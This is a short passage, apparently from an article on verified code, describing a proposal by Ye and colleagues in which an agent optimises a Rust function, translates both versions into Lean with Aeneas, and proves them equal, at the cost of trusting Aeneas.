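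Ye and colleagues suggest a way to avoid both problems for some Rust programs. The existing tool Aeneas translates a subset of Rust into Lean functions. An agent could write a faster function in Rust, translate the old and new versions with Aeneas, and prove the translations equal. The program would still run as Rust, at Rust's speed, but Aeneas would become part of the trusted base.
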